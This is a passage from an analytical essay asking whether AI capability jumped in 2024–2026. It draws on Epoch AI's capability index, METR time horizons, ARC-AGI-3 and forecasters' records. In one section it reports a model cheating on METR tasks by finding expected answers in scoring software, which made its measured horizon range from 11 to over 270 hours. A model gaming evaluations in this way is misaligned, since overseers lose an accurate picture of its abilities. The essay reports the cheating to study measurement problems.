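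The review also considers AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games with the same method. AI Impacts had not checked whether AlphaZero was a jump. If it was, and if people had already been trying to improve on that metric, the group would expect more jumps near AGI. Whether people had already been trying also matters in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

### What each side would count as evidence

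Christiano's prediction about world output is a clear test, because Yudkowsky predicts the opposite. Yudkowsky expects no four-year doubling of world output before an extremely powerful AI transforms the world within days. He also expects output to stay on trend until then, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will hold back the effects of weaker AI. Both therefore expect steady economic growth for now, so it can't favour either view, and the test may settle the matter too late to be useful.

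Measured performance can provide evidence sooner. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the discussion a week later, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been. He asked whether Yudkowsky could say what a graph of chess programs' strength over time looks like, and whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in it. He was treating the whole series of programs as the evidence. AlphaGo's record is hard to use this way because so much of its strength came from extra hardware.

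In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky wrote that if the report was true, it was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He thought so because DeepMind had put substantial effort into its own project in the same area, which on Christiano's view should already have produced something nearly as good.

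Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano counted a solution as evidence merely because nobody had foreseen it. EfficientZero mattered to Yudkowsky because it performed well on a problem that a strong laboratory had already worked on. An unforeseen solution would likewise count against Christiano's view only if people had been trying hard to get AI to do that kind of task and the best earlier systems were much worse at it.

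The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture doesn't meet that standard. GPT-5.5 Pro could produce it too, so the unreleased model had at least one close rival. Yudkowsky could reply that a close rival doesn't rule out a jump, since the nuclear pile was almost the same an hour before it went critical. Both models may have been just past the same threshold.

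## Looking for a jump in the measured trends of AI capability

Christiano wanted to judge AlphaGo against the whole series of earlier programs, and several organisations now keep similar records for language models. A large, broad jump in capability should show up in at least some of these records, whether or not it surprised anyone. A small or narrow jump may be missed because the measurements are noisy and leading models appear only every month or two.

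### Telling a jump from a bend

Analysts calculate a prediction interval to judge whether a new model is far enough above the trend line to count as a level jump. This interval is the range in which the next model should fall if the old trend continues. It allows for the usual scatter of models around the line and for uncertainty about the line itself.

To look for a slope change, analysts fit a line with one bend in it. They try many dates for the bend and keep the one that leaves the smallest errors. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has two more adjustable numbers, so analysts penalise it for them. Two common measures are

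AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is how many numbers the fit can adjust, n is how many data points there are, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower value is better.

Few releases give little power to detect a bend. If n models appear at equal intervals over T years and typically land σ points from the line, the standard error of the slope is

(σ/T) × √(12(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)))

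Suppose σ is 1.2 points and progress speeds up from 14 points a year to 17.5. Five releases over half a year give a standard error of about 3 points a year, so the change of 3.5 could easily be noise. Ten releases over a full year reduce the error to about 1.2 points a year, which makes the change large enough to distinguish from noise. This calculation is optimistic because it treats the old rate as known exactly.

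### How Epoch AI combines the benchmarks

A single benchmark can't support a long trend, because models soon score nearly 100% on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 when it introduced the index. The underlying statistical model assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the results together gives a value of C for every model, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. A score close to 0% or 100% says little about C, so the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

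Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point depends on the formula as well as on the models. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch AI adds data. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a score of 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and looked for a bend in the index using only the 17 that had the highest score when they were released. The best-fitting bend came on 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, an increase of about 85% that Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

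The bent line scored better than a straight line on both AIC (43.6 against 48.8) and BIC (47.0 against 50.4). When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better about 90% of the time on AIC and 80% on BIC. That is good evidence of an acceleration, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date covers 17 months, from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bent line with a curve that gets gradually steeper.

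Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The first two, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting bend and slightly outside the interval for its date. This mismatch may be a product of the method rather than evidence against the explanation, because Epoch AI required the two parts of the line to meet, which rules out a jump.

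A later analysis by Epoch AI fits separate lines to models with and without reasoning. Record-setting models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year, and those with reasoning gained 14. In September 2024 the reasoning line was about 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in about February 2024. A jump in level and a change in slope in September could therefore look like a single change in slope earlier that year.

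In April 2026, Epoch AI tested several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of four capability metrics, and across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

### April to September 2026

On 23 April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro set a record of 161.7 on the ECI. Over the next few months, OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture and the ten results of August. On 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 167. At 14 points a year, the index should have risen by 5.1 points in the 133 days between those dates, and it rose by about 5.3. Lee gives Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That score would make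 the rise slightly smaller than expected.

Epoch AI fitted its line to data from 1 September, before Astra came out, so comparing Astra with the line is a fair test. The line predicted a score of 165.3 for the best model on 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was well inside that interval. A score of 167 is about six weeks ahead of the line, and 166 is less than three weeks ahead.

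To land above the interval, Astra would have had to score about 5.5 points above the line, which is nearly five months of progress. The test could therefore have missed a jump worth three or four months of progress. By AI Impacts' standard, even a moderate jump is worth ten years of progress, or 140 points at this rate.

In Huang's trials, GPT-5.5 Pro disproved Erdős's conjecture eight times out of eight, yet its general capability score was only 1.6 points above the trend line. A model could apparently solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for eighty years while its general capability was about what the trend predicted.

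### What an average can hide

An index built from many benchmarks dilutes a narrow jump. Suppose an index is a simple average, mathematics makes up a fifth of it, and a new model scores 15 points above trend in mathematics and on trend elsewhere. The index would be only 3 points above trend, which is within the normal range.

Lee's breakdown of the ECI shows some unevenness of this kind. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Its mathematical ability was therefore further ahead than its total score suggests, though its two scores differ by only 6 points. Finding out whether mathematical ability had jumped would require fitting a trend to the mathematics scores alone.

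The index also covers only models that Epoch AI can test, and OpenAI used unreleased ones for the May disproof and the matrix manuscript. Its benchmarks don't cover everything that matters, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led the ECI in November, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Other skills can change quickly with little effect on the overall score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

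### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long a task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single benchmark could measure both GPT-2 and the models of 2025. The easiest tasks take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, while an expert needs up to eight hours to make progress on some of the hardest.

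METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It can be written as

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those figures imply that k is about 0.6, so the chance of success falls very gradually as tasks get longer. A task twice as long as the 50% horizon still has a 40% chance of success. So if METR's measured success rates were off by ten percentage points, its estimate of the horizon could be off by a factor of two.

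The interval for Opus 4.5 was correspondingly wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. That range spans three and a half doublings, or about 14 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR said the upper limit was likely noise. Even so, one model's horizon is too uncertain to show a jump of a few months.

A trend fitted to many models is more reliable, but it depends on where the trend starts. METR's first report gave a doubling time of about seven months and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that this possible speed-up was based on only six data points. In January 2026 METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revised set of tasks with more long ones. The table compares the resulting estimates with the earlier one and with a later estimate by the UK AI Security Institute, a government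 body that tests advanced models.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Revised tasks, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Revised tasks, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Revised tasks, from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| UK reading of METR's 80% horizon, May 2026 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times, as they would if progress had accelerated. But a trend line that starts in early 2024 spans the release of the first reasoning models, so any one-off jump in that period would make it steeper. The 89-day doubling time may therefore overstate the lasting rate of progress. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

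Globaia reports a horizon of roughly 17 hours in April 2026, with METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are less reliable. By then, the test set had few tasks left that the best models couldn't do. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon is clearly long, but it is hard to estimate from the data how long, so a real jump in this range would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

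### Shortcuts that change a time horizon

Loopholes distort this measure because they let a model pass a long task without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in the scoring software. METR then has to decide whether to count such a run as a success or a failure, or leave it out.

In a June 2026 post, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The lowest figure puts Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached about 12 hours in February, while the highest would mean a very large jump.

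Such a spread is possible because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A horizon of 11.3 hours means that Sol succeeds at half of the tasks of that length. If its success curve fell as slowly as that of Opus 4.5, a horizon of 71 hours would require success at 75% of the same 11.3-hour tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours would require 86%. Reclassifying a quarter of the runs at that length could therefore multiply the horizon by six.

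METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, but new models may find other loopholes.

### Cyber tasks and abstract puzzles

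The UK AI Security Institute tracks how well models carry out cyber tasks without human help. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, it reported that two recent models had exceeded its trend. How strongly this suggests a jump depends on how far above the trend they landed. If the trend had not changed and models were equally likely to land on either side of it, two in a row would land above it a quarter of the time. Both would land above a 90% prediction interval only about 1 time in 400. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent, which they may not be, since both models took the same tests and any flaw in those tests could favour both.

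Data from outside the laboratory also suggest a rise in capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected users. A model can't raise this count by tampering with a benchmark's scoring. But Anthropic's announcement in April also gave many people a reason to start looking for vulnerabilities, so the rise reflects elicitation as well as capability.

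A test can quickly become too easy to register a jump in capability, as happened with ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. o3's score of 75.7% in December 2024 looked like a break from earlier results. By 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of $0.52 per task, which left little room for improvement. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of environments that people can solve completely. The scores below come from ARC Prize's own reports.

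| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is very fast. But designers of a new benchmark choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero. Three models are also too few to establish a trend, and without an earlier trend on this test, nobody can calculate the size of a discontinuity.

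The two results for Astra come from the same model on the same day. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. Switching from the Standard harness to this one multiplied Astra's odds of success by about 590, while the odds on the Standard harness rose by a factor of about 330 from Opus 4.6 to Astra. Small changes in a score near 100% change these factors greatly, and a score of 99% instead of 99.9% would have reduced the first to 59. Still, anyone who compared Opus 5's 30.2% with Astra's 99.9% would have mistaken a change of harness for progress between models. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure.

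### Anthropic's doubling test

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The faster pace must be sustained and caused by AI, so a brief spurt or an increase due to a larger computing budget would not be enough.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. In August, Anthropic still said that its models had not reached the threshold, and it gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks to examine the claim.

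METR published its findings on 5 November. The measurements used Anthropic's version of the ECI and included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central estimate that scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the estimate concerns well-specified tasks and that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

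This slope change was hard to tell from a level jump while only public models were available. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, announced just over a week later, was only 1.0 point above the same line. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards, but argues that the newer internal models rule this out.

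An example shows why those later models matter so much. Suppose a trend of 14 points a year either jumps once by 6 points and then continues at 14 points a year, or doubles to 28 points a year with no jump.

| Months later | Total rise after a one-off jump | Total rise at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | 14 |
| 9 | 16.5 | 21 |
| 12 | 20 | 28 |

At six months the two explanations differ by one point, which is less than the usual uncertainty in a score. The difference becomes clear only after about a year. METR's evidence covered a year since October 2025 but only about half a year since Mythos, so it depended mostly on the unreleased models, which outsiders cannot retest.

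Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate roughly 70% higher. If the second period ends instead with Fable 5.1 in September 2026, using Lee's score of 164, the rate is about 18 points a year. Anthropic does seem to have sped up, but the highest score from any company kept rising by about 14 points a year, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up with OpenAI.

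The threshold also requires AI to be the cause. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR ruled out faster growth in computing power. METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but probably couldn't explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

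If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, the excess was 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6 times, well above it. So the evidence allows either answer. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

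Anthropic's documents reflect the same uncertainty. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, it said in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But the second is partly a forecast, so citing it as a measurement would be a mistake.

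Outsiders can check very little of the argument about causes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say how much.

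Other measures of productivity give much higher numbers. Staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, although the pace of progress had only about doubled. METR had earlier found that such self-reports are often badly calibrated. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024 to calculate, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output need not double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

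### Breadth, persistence and cause

A jump in general capability should raise scores on tasks that have little in common, persist in later models, and have an identifiable cause that came at the right time. The reasoning models of 2024 meet these conditions better than any other recent candidate. Performance rose on the ECI, on METR's tasks and on a separate mathematics index. The next 13 record-setting models have stayed close to the new trend line, and the new training method is a plausible cause of the jump.

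The three measures are not fully independent, though, because they all rely on tasks that a computer can score, and developers now train models on such tasks. If models improved faster at scorable tasks than at other work, all three measures would accelerate together and exaggerate the change in general capability. Hong's office tasks are useful because they are much less like a benchmark.

The record can also start rising faster when no developer has sped up. Suppose one company's best model scores 150 and gains 10 points a year, while a rival's scores 140 and gains 20. After a year they are level, and from then on the record rises twice as fast because the rival is setting it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) finds this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised 8 times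 in early 2026. Much of that acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total, while its own revenue kept growing about tenfold a year. Looking at each company separately, as METR did with Anthropic, removes this problem.

The mathematical results of 2026 only partly meet the conditions. They span many fields and have continued from May to November. But the overall index had not jumped to match by September, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet identify a cause. The evidence is consistent with either a rapid rise in mathematical ability or steady progress that has passed the level needed to solve many open problems.

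A measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks might help. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining, the first stage of training, and proposed it as a way to monitor the pace of AI. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, has no pass mark, and a model can't improve it by tampering with a task's scoring software. But developers teach models to reason mostly after pretraining, so this measure would probably have missed most of the acceleration of 2024.

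## How forecasters have scored and interpreted their own surprises

Forecasters have published probabilistic forecasts about AI since at least 2019, and some have written about what their misses meant. Because the probabilities are published in advance, anyone can check later how wrong a forecast was and in which direction. The forecaster also can't choose the measure, the starting date or the shape of the curve afterwards, as an analyst fitting a trend to past data can.

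### Scoring a forecast

Two common scores for a yes-or-no question are

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = −log₂(probability given to what actually happened)

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better on both. The logarithmic score is the surprisal of the outcome.

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and experts had given it 8.6%.

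| Probability given to gold | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 3.5 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who had given gold a probability of 0.1% would have a Brier score of 0.998, barely worse than the superforecasters' 0.955, but a logarithmic score of 10, compared with their 5.4.

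Under both scores, forecasters worsen their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and so best, when p equals q.

Scores mean more when averaged over many questions. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) compared language models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The best models seemed to have better Brier scores than the Metaculus crowd, but they did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

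### Four misses in the same direction

One bad score is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Someone who correctly gives a probability of 2.3% to each of 38 unrelated events has a 59% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Several misses in the same direction on related questions are harder to explain as bad luck.

The 2022 forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results, and both the experts and the superforecasters had thought all four outcomes unlikely. The tests included MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

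| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the IMO | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were correlated, because a better language model tends to do better on all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. Even if AI winning gold guaranteed the other three, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply only a 2.3% chance of all four, so the superforecasters very probably underestimated the pace of AI progress.

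The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about all new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide removed by machines that capture it from the air, the superforecasters' median forecast that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

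Earlier AI forecasts had not missed so consistently. Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 check of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### Steinhardt's contest and the leap on MATH

Forecasters can repeatedly underestimate AI progress for three reasons. Progress may have been smooth but faster than they assumed. Capability may have jumped. Or the rules for counting a result, or the effort put into getting it, may have differed from what they had in mind. A contest that Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2021 shows signs of all three.

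Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks, to be settled each June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. These were the forecasts and results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
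| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, they had expected a score of about 52% in 2025, which models reached roughly three years early.

Neither the small prizes, which averaged about $20 per person for each yearly result, nor the website's limit on how wide some intervals could be explains the miss. Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, using software without that limit. Their forecast put 50.3%, the score reached four years earlier, at about the 75th percentile.

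The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model that raised the record from about 7% to 50% in one step. Google happened to publish the paper on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record at closing would still have been about 7%, and the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

The record score on MATH certainly jumped, but it is less clear that capability jumped as much. MATH was new, and one commenter recalled that when people made their forecasts, the only available scores came from two older OpenAI models that nobody had prompted to reason step by step. Google had trained Minerva further on a large amount of mathematical text. Part of the jump probably came from this being the first serious attempt, and only a control run of an older model with the same prompts could show how much. The forecasting error on MMLU was smaller and fits progress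 that was merely faster than expected.

### The forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than he did. Their median forecast for MMLU seems to have been 83%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

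Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected and how much each might add, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons, and he mostly had. But he forgot that later models would train on more data, and that the next record-holder might have had less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, which it did. MATH accuracy rose by 18 points in the year, and Steinhardt anticipated the rise because he had corrected his estimate of the pace of progress. Two questions are a small sample, as he admits, but they suggest that progress that year was fast and fairly regular.

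The contest's rules mattered almost as much as the year's progress. The official MATH result was 69.6%. The paper that reported it also described a method of picking the best of many answers that improved performance by about 10%, but the method used training data that the rules excluded. In August, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run its own code, which would not have counted either because the rules forbade calculators. That ban was sensible because, as one commenter explained, a program can solve many contest problems by trying a thousand options. But a forecaster who overlooked it would have been off by nearly 15 points even if they had judged AI's abilities correctly.

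Forecasters are also sometimes surprised because they haven't heard about recent results. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. By contrast, one participant declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

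### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that three former IMO winners graded its proofs and that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by year's end at under 20%. The markets used slightly stricter criteria, so the low odds may partly reflect doubt about whether a result would meet them.

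Measured in points, the gold medal was a modest improvement. A year earlier, two Google DeepMind systems had together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. Traders in 2025 could have known about that result, which came too late for the superforecasters of 2022. Because a medal also has a cut-off score, a small improvement can be enough to resolve a forecasting question as "yes".

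OpenAI's method was a bigger change. DeepMind's systems had worked in a formal language and needed up to three days for some problems. OpenAI says its model wrote its proofs in ordinary text, without tools, in two sessions of four and a half hours, and that the company had not trained it specifically for the IMO. In June the mathematician Terence Tao had said that such problems were too hard for AI to solve in real time, because training would require people to grade huge numbers of long proofs, and "you can't hire enough humans to grade those". OpenAI apparently found a way around the shortage of human graders.

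The 2022 forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, and they came before the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024. The medal is weak evidence of a further jump in 2025. Tao's surprise is more interesting because he had named a specific obstacle. Language models may well have suddenly improved at writing long proofs, but showing this would require scores from earlier language models on comparable problems, with comparable reasoning time.

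### A group that was hardly surprised

A different group did much better at predicting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through X and a monthly newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
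|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

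The median forecast for very hard mathematics was almost exactly right, despite a large rise in the score from 2% to 40.7%. Some respondents had a useful hint, because OpenAI's o3 had already reached 24% around the time of the survey and the organisers later updated the reference numbers. Still, these results support the view that progress in 2025 was fast but not erratic. The benchmarks held few surprises for people who already expected fast progress.

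The forecasters underestimated Cybench scores, partly because some thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in cybersecurity, which was a mistake about reporting rather than capability. They also underestimated revenue by nearly half, so accurate forecasts of test scores don't guarantee accurate forecasts of other outcomes. Many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew by about 4.8 times.

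### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public each month. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

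That may be right, but this score can prove little, as a reader's comment shows. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four best models had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still solve five or more of 15 about one time in twenty. The forecast was too low under the question's rules, but solving two more problems than the earlier models had solved together is poor evidence of a jump.

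The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more informative. When the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

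Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months requires a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The UK AI Security Institute's more recent estimate, a doubling every 4.2 months, would put the horizon at 6 hours by the end of the year. The median expert was either using an old trend or expecting a slowdown.

Another answer suggests that the panel expected a slowdown. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster chose 2028. Even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, a model would get there by September 2027. Perhaps some panelists doubted that METR's tasks could measure such long horizons, or they expected progress to run into limits. The early result for Mythos didn't require a jump, because it was about one doubling above the previous record, or four to five months of progress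 at the recent pace. The miss is better evidence that the panel assumed too slow a trend.

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would match them at forecasting. In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary gave a misleading impression of the full report. By July, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute had announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the same test.

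The forecast may still turn out to be about right, because drawing level falls short of winning. Elicitation also explains some of the gains. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and that the best systems come from small firms that add their own techniques to other companies' language models. Some combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer. A forecaster who looked only at the underlying models could easily have missed how much these techniques would add.

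### How forecasters changed their minds

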